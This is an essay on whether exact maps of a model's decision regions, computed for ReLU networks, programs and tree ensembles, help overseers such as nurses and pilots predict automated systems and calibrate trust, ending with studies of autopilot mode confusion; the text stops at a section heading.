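# Do exact maps of a model's decision regions help overseers anticipate its behavior?

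## The question and the ideas it rests on

People who supervise automated systems need to anticipate how those systems will behave. Suppose a nurse works on a hospital ward where a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a few categories, reads each patient's heart rate and oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen) every few seconds and either sounds an alarm or stays silent. She needs a fair idea of what the classifier will do next so that she can decide which patients she can leave for ten minutes and which she should check even if no alarm sounds. For some classifiers, engineers can compute a complete and exact account of which inputs lead to which outputs. The question is whether such an account would help her predict the alarm and trust it where she should, or give her more information than she can use.

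Suppose the classifier follows an invented rule, much simpler than most real ones. The alarm sounds if saturation is below 88 percent, or if saturation is below 93 percent and the heart rate is above 120 beats a minute. On a chart with heart rate on the horizontal axis and saturation on the vertical axis, the alarms fill a strip along the bottom and a block on top of the strip's right-hand end.

A decision region is a set of inputs for which a system gives the same output or takes the same action. On the ward alarm's chart, the strip and the block together make one decision region, and the rest of the chart, where the alarm is silent, makes the other. If h is the system, D is the input domain and a is one of the possible outputs, then the decision region for a is the set of all x in D for which h(x) = a. An exact map describes all the decision regions in a stated input domain and agrees with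 the system on every input there. The ward alarm's two-part rule is already an exact map over, say, heart rates from 20 to 250 and saturations from 50 to 100.

Requiring exact maps rules out much of what is offered as explanation. *Coloring black boxes* (2018), a paper on visualizing neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights), warns about translating a network into approximate logical rules. Such rules divide the space of inputs into boxes or ellipsoids, which severely distorts the network's real borders. An approximate map of the ward alarm might omit the block and still agree with the classifier for nearly every patient.

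An overseer is a person or program responsible for noticing, correcting or stopping a system's wrong actions. The nurse is an overseer, and so is a second program that pages a doctor when a patient's saturation keeps falling and the alarm stays silent. The nurse works from a mental model, the simplified picture of a system that a person uses to predict it. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) reviewed the idea across engineering and psychology. They defined mental models as what people use to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict its next state. They also worried that the term could become so broad that it meant only "knowledge". Tying it to prediction helps keep it narrower, because a prediction can turn out wrong.

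Suppose the nurse's mental model is that the alarm goes off when saturation is below 88. Her prediction, m(x), matches h(x) everywhere on the chart except in the block. A patient with a saturation of 90 and a heart rate of 130 therefore sets off an alarm she did not expect, a small example of what aviation researchers call an automation surprise. How much this matters to her depends on how many of her patients fall in the block.

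Researchers test how good people's mental models are by asking them for predictions. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two such tests, and Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, adapted them for experiments. In forward simulation, a person predicts a model's output for a given input, such as whether the alarm will sound for a patient with a heart rate of 130 and an oxygen saturation of 90. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees one output and its explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input. For example, the person is told that the alarm sounded for that patient because oxygen was low and the heart was fast, then predicts whether it would still sound if the heart rate fell to 100 and oxygen stayed the same (it would not). Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual test asked people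 what would have to change for the output to change. Hase and Bansal switched to predictions on edited inputs because these are easier to collect in quantity.

A raw score on either test means little, since the nurse would get many cases right with no explanation at all. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, who put a language model in the place of the human predictor, therefore measure the worth of an explanation as a difference:

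Δ = (score with the explanation) − (score without it)

A negative Δ means that the explanation made prediction worse. Hase and Bansal add two precautions. They test people on cases other than the ones explained, because an explanation can reveal the model's output for the case it explains. They also balance cases the model gets right with cases it gets wrong, so that nobody scores well just by knowing the correct answer to the task.

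Exact maps are hard to reconcile with the first of those precautions, because a map covers every possible test case by definition. If the nurse keeps the map during the test, she does forward simulation by looking up the answer, and the test measures whether she can find the right region. If the experimenter takes the map away, the test measures what she remembers of it. A good result on either version of the test is weak evidence about how she would do on the other.

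Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what drives the model's output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this property "correctness". Suppose someone tells the nurse that the alarm for the patient with oxygen at 90 and a heart rate of 130 sounded "because oxygen was low". Any clinician would find that plausible, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the heart rate. If the nurse believes it, she will expect an alarm when oxygen is 90 and the heart rate is 100, but none will sound.

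Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches the system's reliability in each case. The nurse's trust is well calibrated if she acts at once on alarms from patients whose alarms are nearly always genuine, and checks by hand when a patient has cold fingers and the finger clip may read low. In *Trust in automation*, an older review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, Lee and See instead treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. They use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the automation can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Their examples of overtrust include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. As an example of distrust, they describe how some paper-mill operators rejected automated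 controllers that could have served them. Lee and See also ask how specific trust is, meaning whether it attaches to a whole system or varies with the system's functions and the situation. A map divided into regions should help most with specificity, if it helps at all.

### Predicting, explaining and judging

An overseer may want to know what a system will do, why it does it, and whether it will be right. These questions are easy to confuse, and a good answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to the others. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists questions that lead users to seek an explanation, and they cover all three concerns: "What will it do next?", "Why didn't it do z?", and "How do I avoid the failure modes?"

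An exact map shows what the system will do for any input in the map's domain. It also shows what the system would have done if some input had been different, because the changed input is on the map too.

A map only partly explains why the system behaves as it does. The nurse can see that the patient at 90 and 130 lies in the block, and that a slower heart would have moved him out of it. She cannot see why the border runs at 93 percent rather than 92, or how the program arrives at its output. Two classifiers that work very differently, such as a table of stored answers and a neural network, can have the same exact map, and they may behave nothing alike outside the mapped domain or after retraining. *VeriX* (2022), a paper that uses verification tools to build explanations, notes that proving a network has some property, or finding a counterexample, does not explain why the network makes a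 particular prediction.

A map of decision regions doesn't show whether the system will be right. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) discuss a doctor who gets advice from a classifier on whether to place a patient in a costly outpatient program. They argue that the doctor needs to learn the classifier's error boundary, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. They caution against confusing this with the decision boundary, where the model's output changes. A decision region contains the inputs where h(x) = a. Drawing the error boundary requires comparing h(x) with the correct action, which depends on facts about patients and can't be computed from the program.

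Sometimes the inputs do not determine whether the model is right. Two patients on the ward might both have a saturation of 87 and a heart rate of 80. One has chronic lung disease and is usually at 87, while the other was at 98 an hour ago. The alarm sounds for both, as the map predicts, but it is right only about the second. Bansal and colleagues call an error boundary stochastic when it does not separate all the mistakes from the correct outputs. One cause is that the machine and the person have access to different information. For instance, a doctor may know that a patient does not take a prescribed medication when the record does not show this.

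*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) explains how a person can have one of these abilities without the others. It divides understanding into six clusters of abilities, including predicting, explaining and assessing, where assessing means telling when an output is inadequate. Its running example is a system that ranks job applicants. A consultant who has seen many applicants go through the system can predict that a client will rank well without knowing how the ranking works. Someone can spot an absurd output without having been able to predict it. A person who can explain the system in detail may still be unable to assess whether an output was appropriate, because they don't know enough about the field it is applied to. The clusters form a rough order of difficulty, but Speith and colleagues do not treat the more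 demanding abilities as the goal in every case. Which ability a person needs depends on their task, and an overseer who has to override a system's mistakes needs to be able to assess its outputs. Exact maps offer overseers the ability to predict outputs, in the hope that this will also help them assess those outputs.

### The argument for exact maps

That hope rests on a chain of reasoning with five premises.

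1. Engineers can obtain an exact map of the system.
2. Overseers err because their mental model departs from the system.
3. A correct account of the system improves their predictions.
4. People can take in a complete account, or consult it when they need it.
5. Better prediction leads to better-placed trust.

If all five premises hold, giving overseers exact maps should improve oversight. Any one of them can fail even if the others hold, so the argument is more fragile than it looks. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize a similar sequence, in which good explanations produce good mental models, which in turn produce appropriate trust and good performance.

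Obtaining a map may be impossible, partly because a system can have too many possible inputs to list. In whole numbers, the ward alarm has 51 × 231 = 11,781 possible inputs, which any laptop can list. A monitor with ten readings at a hundred levels each has 10^20, which is far too many. Doshi-Velez and Kim were referring to this problem when they wrote that listing all possible outputs for all possible inputs may be infeasible. Methods that compute decision regions avoid it by describing whole sets of inputs at once, but they need a system whose formula is fixed and known. Hoefer, in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, cites the design researcher Donald Norman's demand that the designer's own model of a system be "accurate, consistent, and complete", and argues that a language model inside the product makes completeness very difficult or even impossible. Similar requests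 can produce different outputs, and the maker can replace the underlying model without changing the interface. Updating a simple classifier also invalidates any map made before the update.

The case for exact maps also assumes that overseers make mistakes because they misunderstand the system. The nurse may know the alarm rule by heart and still miss an alarm because three others are sounding. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence and lack of time among the things that affect what operators do, whatever they believe about the automation. On a ward where these cause most failures, even a perfect map would not address the main problem.

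Baer and colleagues split the claim that a correct account improves prediction into two links. The explanation must accurately reflect the model, and that accuracy must then carry over into human understanding. Researchers have worked mostly on the first link and have usually assumed the second. Exact maps let a sceptic test the second link separately, because they are accurate by construction, at least about the system's outward behavior. If people who have absorbed an exact map still predict badly, errors in the map can't be the reason. Baer and colleagues also raise the possibility that people may build useful mental models from imperfect explanations, so long as enough of the information survives, which would weaken the case for exact maps. "It goes off below 88" is such a model. If cases almost never fall in the block, correcting that model gains the nurse very little.

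A complete account may be worth having and still be too much for a person to take in. A map with two regions fits on a card, but one with four thousand may be just as correct and of no use to a person with a patient in front of her. Hoffman and colleagues warn that an explanation can overwhelm people with details, and that this can suppress curiosity and reinforce a flawed mental model. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that someone making a decision at the bedside or in a running plant needs an explanation they can understand quickly, whereas a scientist may have hours. Consulting a map is easier than learning it, but only if the overseer suspects that she needs to look something up, and the nurse who is sure of her rule has no reason to. Programs that act as overseers avoid most of this difficulty because they can easily search four thousand regions.

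The last premise links prediction to trust, but predicting what a system will do is different from knowing whether it will be right. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), summarizing earlier definitions of trust in automation, describe a first stage in which the operator forms a mental model accurate enough to understand and predict the system, and a second that concerns the system's ability to perform its tasks correctly. An exact map helps with the first stage, but it helps with the second only when the overseer adds knowledge of her own. A nurse who knows that the alarm will sound at 87, and that 87 is normal for the man with lung disease, can discount that alarm before it sounds. If she didn't know what was normal for each patient, she could predict every alarm on the ward without knowing which ones needed a response. She might even do worse than before if she came to assume that a system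 that never surprises her is seldom wrong.

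## What an exact map is and how one is computed

The argument for exact maps assumes that engineers can obtain one. They can for the ward alarm, because someone wrote down its rule. A neural network has weights instead of a written rule, but for one common kind of network, engineers can compute an exact map from the weights alone.

These networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results and a constant. It outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, or max(0, w·x + b). The unit is on when the sum is positive and off otherwise. With two inputs, the sum is zero along a straight line, so each unit in the first layer divides the input plane into a side where it is on and a side where it is off. With three inputs the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the equivalent flat boundary in higher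 dimensions.

For any one pattern of on and off units, nothing nonlinear remains. An off unit contributes zero, an on unit only multiplies and adds, and the whole network reduces to one linear formula. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, give it for a network with two hidden layers:

f(x) = Ax + D, where A = W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁

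W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the layers' weights. S₁ and S₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off, and D collects the constants. Each unit also puts one linear inequality on the inputs. The inputs that satisfy all these inequalities fill a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides (a polygon when there are two inputs). Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* that such a network is mathematically equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, one for each polyhedron.

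A linear region is a set of inputs on which the network computes the same linear formula. Its boundaries may differ from those of the decision regions, which are defined by the network's outputs.

### A network with two units

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1:

output = max(0, x + y − 1) − max(0, x − 0.5)

An alarm sounds when the output is positive. The first unit is on when the input lies above the diagonal line x + y = 1, and the second is on when the input lies to the right of the vertical line x = 0.5. The lines cross in the middle of the square and cut it into four linear regions.

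| Linear region | First unit | Second unit | Output | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0.5 and x + y ≤ 1 | off | off | 0 | never |
| x ≤ 0.5 and x + y > 1 | on | off | x + y − 1 | always |
| x > 0.5 and x + y ≤ 1 | off | on | 0.5 − x | never |
| x > 0.5 and x + y > 1 | on | on | y − 0.5 | when y > 0.5 |

When both units are on, the output is (x + y − 1) − (x − 0.5), and x cancels out.

Together, the four rows mean that the alarm sounds exactly when y exceeds both 1 − x and 0.5. In the left half of the square, it sounds when y exceeds 1 − x, which is at least 0.5 there. In the right half, it sounds when y exceeds 0.5, which is at least 1 − x there.

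The linear region where both units are on contains some inputs that sound the alarm and some that don't, because the line y = 0.5 runs through it. The silent decision region covers part of this linear region and all of two others. An overseer who wants to know when the alarm will sound needs only the rule, though an engineer who wants to change the weights may need all four formulas.

### Finding the regions layer by layer

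*Dissecting Deep Neural Networks* (Robinson, Rasheed and San, 2019) describes a procedure for computing an exact map of any fully connected ReLU network, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The procedure starts with the whole input domain as a single region. It takes the first layer's units one at a time, checks which existing regions each unit's boundary passes through, and cuts those regions in two. Each check is a linear program, a standard computation that can determine whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. After finishing the layer, the procedure computes each region's formula by setting the off units to zero, then repeats the cutting inside every region for the next layer.

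Boundaries from later layers bend because the input to a second-layer unit follows a different linear formula in each region. The unit's boundary therefore has a different slope in each region, although the pieces join up. Suppose the two-unit network gains a further unit that turns on when the old output exceeds 0.1. Its boundary is the diagonal x + y = 1.1 to the left of x = 0.5 and the horizontal line y = 0.6 to the right, and the two pieces meet at (0.5, 0.6). The old output never rises above zero in the other two linear regions, so the new boundary does not enter them. It splits each of the two regions it crosses, so the four regions become six.

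Dethise and Canini get the same kind of result with an off-the-shelf solver in *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*. They represent each unit's state as a binary variable and have the solver find a pattern of states that some input produces. They then exclude that pattern and run the solver again, repeating this until no patterns remain.

The engineer computes the decision regions from the linear regions. A classifier usually has one output per action and takes the action with the largest output. Inside a linear region, every output is a linear function of the input, so the border between two actions is straight. The engineer divides each linear region along these borders and joins all the pieces that share an action.

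### Accounts that resemble exact maps

A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to imitate the original. The rule "the alarm sounds when y exceeds 0.5" would be a good surrogate for the two-unit network. It agrees with the network on 87.5 percent of the square and fails in a triangle on the left, where y is above 0.5 but below 1 − x. Chu and colleagues argue that a gap always remains between a surrogate and the network it imitates, since nothing guarantees that the surrogate can reproduce the network's behavior.

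A local explanation describes one case. At the point (0.8, 0.6) the output is y − 0.5, so a correct local explanation is that only y matters. At (0.2, 0.9) the output is x + y − 1, so both inputs matter equally. The first explanation is true only inside its own linear region, and someone who applies it at (0.2, 0.6) will wrongly expect an alarm.

Many local explanations are also approximate. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, estimate the influence of each input from small changes to the data, and Barua and colleagues note that the results can depend on the random seed. Their method, Re3, instead computes the exact formula for the region that contains the case. Dethise and Canini add the region's borders, which show how far the formula holds and make the explanation one piece of an exact map.

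An engineer makes a sampled plot by running the network at many points, often on a grid, and coloring each point by the output. The plot can look just like an exact map, but it can miss a region narrower than the spacing between points because the network is run only at those points.

A slice is a line or plane through the input space. Engineers compute a map on it by holding the other inputs fixed or tying them together. The map can be exact on that slice and wrong elsewhere. With x fixed at 0.8, for example, the alarm sounds when y exceeds 0.5, but with x fixed at 0.2, it sounds when y exceeds 0.8. Most published pictures of networks with more than two inputs show slices, which is easy to forget when looking at them.

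### Exact plots of a collision-avoidance network

The best-known example concerns ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) studied a neural network for this task in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*. The network's five inputs describe the positions and motion of the aircraft receiving the advice, called the "ownship", and an intruder. Its five outputs represent "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

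Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, SyReNN, represents a network as a list of polygons, each paired with the linear formula that applies inside it. Each polygon is stored as a list of corners. For each unit, SyReNN checks the corners in order to find where the unit's sum changes sign, and cuts the polygon there. Sotoudeh and Thakur mapped the advice for every position of the intruder, holding the intruder's heading and both speeds fixed, for eight combinations of heading and speed. Each map contained between 30,769 and 38,965 linear regions and took 10 to 13 seconds to compute.

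They also tried DeepPoly, an earlier tool that computes lower and upper bounds on a network's output, on this network. Even when they divided each slice into 10,000 squares and analyzed each square separately, DeepPoly's map was less precise than the exact one and took longer to compute, at more than two minutes per slice.

Most of the plotted advice looked sensible. When the intruder was close on the left, for example, the network's output was a hard right turn. But the plot had a band behind the ownship and to its left where the output was "weak left", which would turn the ownship toward the intruder. The plot also had pockets of strong turns inside areas of weak ones.

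Sotoudeh and Thakur then edited a few weights to remove the band. They specified the advice they wanted and converted it into conditions on the network's output at a finite set of points. The unedited network already met 99.6 percent of these conditions, so a tester who checked a modest sample of the points might well have found nothing wrong. That is a fair reason to compute the whole slice.

Only someone who knew which way an aircraft should turn could tell that the band was a mistake. A map of one slice also did not show how the network would behave in others. When Sotoudeh and Thakur raised both aircraft's speeds by 50 kilometers per hour, most of their repairs still worked. But an edit meant to make the left and right turns more symmetrical had created a small patch of "strong right" inside an area of "weak left" at the higher speeds.

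*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) extended exact plotting to a wide range of larger networks. It also works on a bounded two-dimensional slice. It treats the boundaries as the edges of a graph and finds the regions by searching for the graph's smallest loops. For a one-layer network with 1,000 units and about 8,000 inputs, it found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, it took about seven minutes to find a thousand regions.

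An engineer cannot usefully map an image classifier by varying two pixels and holding the rest fixed, because hardly any of the resulting images would be recognizable. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) instead shows a plane through three training images, where each point is a mixture of the three and all the pixels vary together. The paper leaves higher-dimensional slices to future work.

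SplineCam can also produce inputs that lie exactly on a decision boundary. Humayun and colleagues did this for a network that reads handwritten digits, and some of the images on the boundary between 2 and 3 were plainly 3s. This suggests that the network had misplaced the boundary, since a well-placed one would run through ambiguous shapes. Looking at such images is a more practical use of an exact boundary than reading its equation, because anyone can judge a digit by eye.

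### How many regions there are

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the largest possible number of linear regions for a single layer of n ReLUs with d inputs:

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. The two-unit network reaches the limit, since 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Ten units with two inputs allow 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions, and fifty units with five inputs allow 2,369,936. A network of any depth with N units has at most 2^N on-off patterns, which gives a cruder limit of about 10^15 regions for fifty units.

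Actual counts are often far lower. Robinson and colleagues trained a network with 15 units in the first layer and 5 in the second to reproduce the motion of a pendulum from its angle and speed. They found 116 regions out of a possible 1,936. The formula allows at most 121 regions after the first layer, and the second layer can cut each of those into at most 16.

One reason is that many patterns of on and off units cannot occur. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two units that both depend on x + y. One turns on when the sum passes −1 and the other when it passes 0, so no input can turn on the second unit and leave the first one off. Their boundaries are parallel and divide the plane into three regions instead of four. Boundaries can also cross outside the domain, where the regions they create don't need to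 be listed. In deeper layers, a unit may stay on, or stay off, throughout most of the regions it could have divided.

Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, use these impossible patterns to shorten the search for regions. Their basic algorithm goes through every combination of unit states, which means about 3.4 quadrillion candidate regions for a network with fifty hidden units and one output. Their improved version checks at each layer whether any input satisfies the conditions so far. If none does, it skips every combination that includes those conditions. Among the 1,100 random networks they generated, the largest map had 1,852 regions and came from a network with five layers of ten units. For networks with fifty units arranged as ten layers of five, the largest map had 228 regions.

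Those networks had random weights, so the counts are weak evidence about trained ones, and Preto and Finger expect difficulty with networks of realistic size. The ACAS Xu slices, which have over 30,000 regions in just two dimensions, are better evidence of this difficulty. Robinson and colleagues converted a network with 31,835 regions in about a minute on a desktop computer, but they stopped at four inputs because larger cases took too long. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) still describes the exact calculation as intractable for most networks.

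Counting a network's linear pieces is much easier along a straight line through the input space. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) does this and compares the total with a proven ceiling, which for five layers of 32 units is 33^5, or about 39 million pieces per line. Sattelberg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the count along a line in an untrained network grew roughly in proportion to the number of units, which would leave it far below such a ceiling.

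Gaines and Bi also prove that a region has on average at most 2d neighbors, where d is the number of inputs, however large the network is. With two inputs the limit is four, and Humayun and colleagues had already observed that the average number of edges per region in their slices settles at four. With five inputs the limit is ten. A program that knows which region the current input is in could therefore examine the adjacent regions with fairly little computation, even when listing every region is infeasible.

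Merging neighboring linear regions where the system does the same thing shrinks a map further, and an overseer has no use for the borders this removes. The pendulum network had many small regions that, according to Robinson and colleagues, contributed little to the shape of its output. In the ACAS Xu slices, tens of thousands of linear regions merge into areas of just five colors. The remaining shapes can still be intricate, since the border between two colors may turn a corner wherever it passes from one linear region to the next. The length of the merged description depends on how many linear regions the border crosses, and a network with a huge number of regions may still have a simple border.

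An overseer loses nothing they need when regions that share an action are merged. Clustering regions whose formulas are merely similar, however, produces a surrogate for the network rather than an exact map. Sattelberg and colleagues clustered the linear regions of networks that classify handwritten digits in this way and preserved much of the accuracy.

### Programs and tree ensembles

Ordinary programs have regions too, because each "if" statement divides the inputs. Imandra, which sells automated reasoning software, offers a tool that finds these regions, a process it calls region decomposition. For each region, the tool lists the conditions an input must meet, the result, and some sample inputs.

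One of the company's teaching examples is a program of about ten lines that takes a whole number. Its overlapping branches are hard to follow by eye. The inputs 21, 22, 23 and 24 produce 141, 142, 29 and 113. The number 23 belongs with the numbers from 70 to 99, which all produce 29 too. A reader who tried a few values and guessed the rest could easily miss this, but a list of regions shows it.

A larger example models how the Swiss stock exchange sets the price of a trade. Two of its regions share ten conditions and differ in the eleventh, whether the next sell order is priced below a reference price. That condition determines whether the trade happens at the sell order's price or at the reference price.

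The user can shorten a map in two ways, by adding a side condition that restricts it to a smaller domain or by telling the tool to treat part of the program as a closed box. Imandra demonstrates the second with a program that ranks transactions by value and then by date. The map has more than a dozen regions if the tool analyzes the date comparison, but only two if it treats the comparison as a closed box. In one of those two, the result is given only as whatever the comparison returns. The short map therefore hides the fact that the comparison, which is supposed to test whether one date is earlier than another, returns "true" when the dates are identical. The long map has a region for that case.

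Tree ensembles also have exact maps. A decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold until it reaches an answer, and an ensemble combines the answers of many trees. Suppose an ensemble for the hospital ward has three tiny trees. One outputs "alarm" if oxygen saturation is below 88, another if saturation is below 93, and the last if the heart rate is above 120. The ensemble sounds the alarm when at least two trees output "alarm".

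The thresholds divide the chart into three bands of saturation and two of heart rate, which makes six cells. When saturation is below 88, both saturation trees output "alarm", which is enough to raise one. Between 88 and 93, only one of them does, so the result depends on heart rate. At 93 or above, at most one tree can output "alarm", so there is no alarm. The map matches the ward alarm's original rule exactly, and a single tree with three comparisons can express that rule.

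Vidal and Schiffer's *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) addresses the general problem of finding the smallest single tree that reproduces an ensemble's decisions everywhere. It proves that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. It also gives an algorithm that works on many real datasets, and a way to prune redundancies that nobody could detect in the original ensemble. Like a surrogate, the resulting tree is a simple model that stands in for a complicated one, but it never disagrees with the ensemble.

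*Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) reports that born-again trees contain many regions that do not help to classify samples. These regions arise because the tree has to match the ensemble exactly, even for combinations of inputs that never occur in practice. An approximate surrogate could leave those combinations out.

A tree has to repeat a series of comparisons wherever it is needed, but a decision diagram saves space by storing the series once and having several branches lead to it. An algebraic decision diagram has numbers at its endpoints, so an engineer can turn each tree into a diagram that gives 1 for "alarm" and 0 for silence. Adding these diagrams gives the number of trees in favor of an alarm for every input. Replacing each total with the ensemble's decision then merges the branches that lead to the same action. On the ward, the cells with totals of two and three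 become one alarm region.

### What exactness leaves out

An exact map describes a model only within the domain it was computed for. Sotoudeh and Thakur imagine a network that predicts cancer from a patient's age and the share of close relatives who died of the disease. The network will produce a prediction even for a 1,000-year-old who has lost 110 percent of close relatives to it, and it makes sense to leave such impossible inputs off the map. But some inputs outside the domain do occur in practice. The ward alarm's map covers saturations from 50 to 100, so it doesn't show what the alarm will do if the clip falls off a patient's finger and the monitor sends a zero.

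A map can also cover too much. Sattelberg and colleagues point out that some regions lie outside the range of the data, and others lie inside it but are too small to contain any real cases. An overseer who studies every region may spend most of her time on situations that never arise.

The map may also be exact for a slightly different system from the one being studied. ReLU networks have linear regions because their units are piecewise linear. A smooth curve such as x² is not linear over any interval, so no finite list of linear formulas can match it. Sotoudeh and Thakur analyzed an upright-pendulum controller with smooth units by first replacing those units with piecewise linear ones, so their proofs apply to the modified controller. Rounding matters much less. Humayun and colleagues call their method exact up to machine precision, and Dethise and Canini's solver works to eight decimal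 places.

Conditions on the inputs are useful only if the person reading them understands what the inputs mean. A condition such as "saturation below 88" means something to a reader. But for images of handwritten digits in a common test set, a region's border is an inequality over the brightness of all 784 pixels (28 × 28), which is hard to interpret. Dethise and Canini openly restrict their aims to small networks with intelligible inputs, which is a severe limit.

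A map of single decisions does not directly show where a series of decisions leads. Sotoudeh and Thakur combined the controller's map for the upright pendulum with equations for its motion, then tracked every state the pendulum could reach from a range of safe starting positions. After about half an hour of computation, they found a case that left the safe range on the 51st step. A person looking at the map of one step would have had little chance of noticing this case.

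Finally, a system may respond differently to the same input because of something it has stored. Suppose the ward alarm has a button that silences it for two minutes. A saturation of 85 now sets off the alarm at some times and not at others, so no map of heart rate and saturation alone can be exact. The engineer can make the map exact again by adding the time since the last press as a third input. If the timer counts in seconds up to 120, this multiplies the number of possible inputs by 121 but adds only one condition to the rule, that two minutes have passed since the last press. A nurse who has just come on shift still can't use the map unless she knows whether anyone pressed the button in the last two minutes.

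## What operators get wrong about automated modes

The silence button gives the ward alarm a second mode, meaning an internal state that changes how a system responds to the same input. Airliner autopilots have many more modes, and researchers have spent decades recording what pilots get wrong about them. Their findings bear on the premise that overseers make mistakes because their mental model of a system doesn't match how it works.

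In *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*, Vakil (1996) defines an autopilot mode by its targets, the controls it uses to reach them and the conditions that end it. In vertical speed mode, the target might be a climb of 1,000 feet a minute. The autopilot controls the climb by raising or lowering the nose, and controls airspeed with the engines. When the aircraft nears the altitude the pilot has chosen, the autopilot switches to a mode that levels the aircraft off.

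A mode can change because the pilot presses a button, or because the pilot armed the new mode earlier and the aircraft has now met the condition for it. The autopilot can also change modes without being asked, usually to keep the aircraft within safe limits, for example when it is flying too fast. Even the ward alarm changes mode in two ways, since it goes silent when the nurse presses the button and comes back by itself after two minutes.

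Mode confusion means the operator is mistaken about which mode the system is in. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) uses the term more broadly, to include crews who do not fully understand what the automation does in a given mode. The narrower sense is more useful here because it keeps the two errors separate, and an account of the rules would help a crew that misunderstands a mode more than a crew that is mistaken about which mode the system is in.

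An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect. Mode confusion does not always lead to surprise. For example, a nurse who thinks the alarm is on when a colleague has just silenced it will not notice her mistake as long as her patients stay well. Surprise can also occur without confusion, if the operator knows the mode but not its rules or if the equipment has failed.

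### Two modes behind one number

The Airbus A320's autopilot has two easily confused modes. In flight path angle mode, the pilot sets the slope of the descent in degrees. In vertical speed mode, the pilot sets the rate of descent in feet per minute. Both modes use the same knob and display window, and a push-button switches between them. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) reports that "-32" on the original panel could mean either 3.2 degrees or 3,200 feet per minute. In Vakil's slightly different account, a decimal point and a text label distinguished the two.

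The rate of descent is the ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the descent angle. At 150 knots, an aircraft descending at 3.2 degrees therefore loses about 850 feet a minute. Entering the same digits in vertical speed mode sets a rate nearly four times as high.

On January 20, 1992, an A320 approaching Strasbourg descended at about 3,300 feet a minute and hit high ground. The correct path sloped down at about 3.3 degrees. Johnson and Pritchett report speculation that the crew had selected the wrong mode and did not recognize the problem in the roughly 47 seconds before impact.

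Two other crews made the same mistake and recovered. At Gatwick in 1988, the pilot abandoned the approach after an automatic warning that the ground was too close. The Strasbourg aircraft had no such warning system. Near San Diego in 1990, a distracted crew first reduced the commanded descent rate to 1,200 feet a minute but left the aircraft in the wrong mode. The aircraft sank well below its permitted altitude before the crew recognized the error and pulled up.

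Johnson and Pritchett recreated the error in a simulator with twelve airline pilots, who averaged 9,800 flight hours. They briefed the pilots on the A320's modes but told them the study was about a head-up display, a glass screen that shows flight data in front of the windshield. Each pilot called out autopilot settings, and an experimenter acting as copilot entered them. On the fourth approach, the experimenter selected vertical speed mode instead of the flight path angle mode the pilot had asked for.

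One pilot noticed immediately and asked for the correct mode. Another took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet. Six took control only after losing about 2,800 feet, at about 500 feet above the ground, and four flew into the simulated terrain. Johnson and Pritchett conclude that ten of the twelve did not detect the high descent rate before a significant deviation from the intended path.

All twelve pilots remarked on the descent rate at some point. Some asked for speed brakes or a shallower flight path angle, still unaware that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode. Others hesitated because they thought the steep descent was necessary to hold the angle they had requested. Only two noticed the mode labels, both after taking control.

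None of the pilots had flown an A320 or used a head-up display, and the copilot, who would normally help catch such an error, had caused it. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often trained crews would miss the wrong mode. It is more useful for showing how a pilot can see what the aircraft is doing, know something is wrong, and still not work out which mode would explain it.

### How common surprises are

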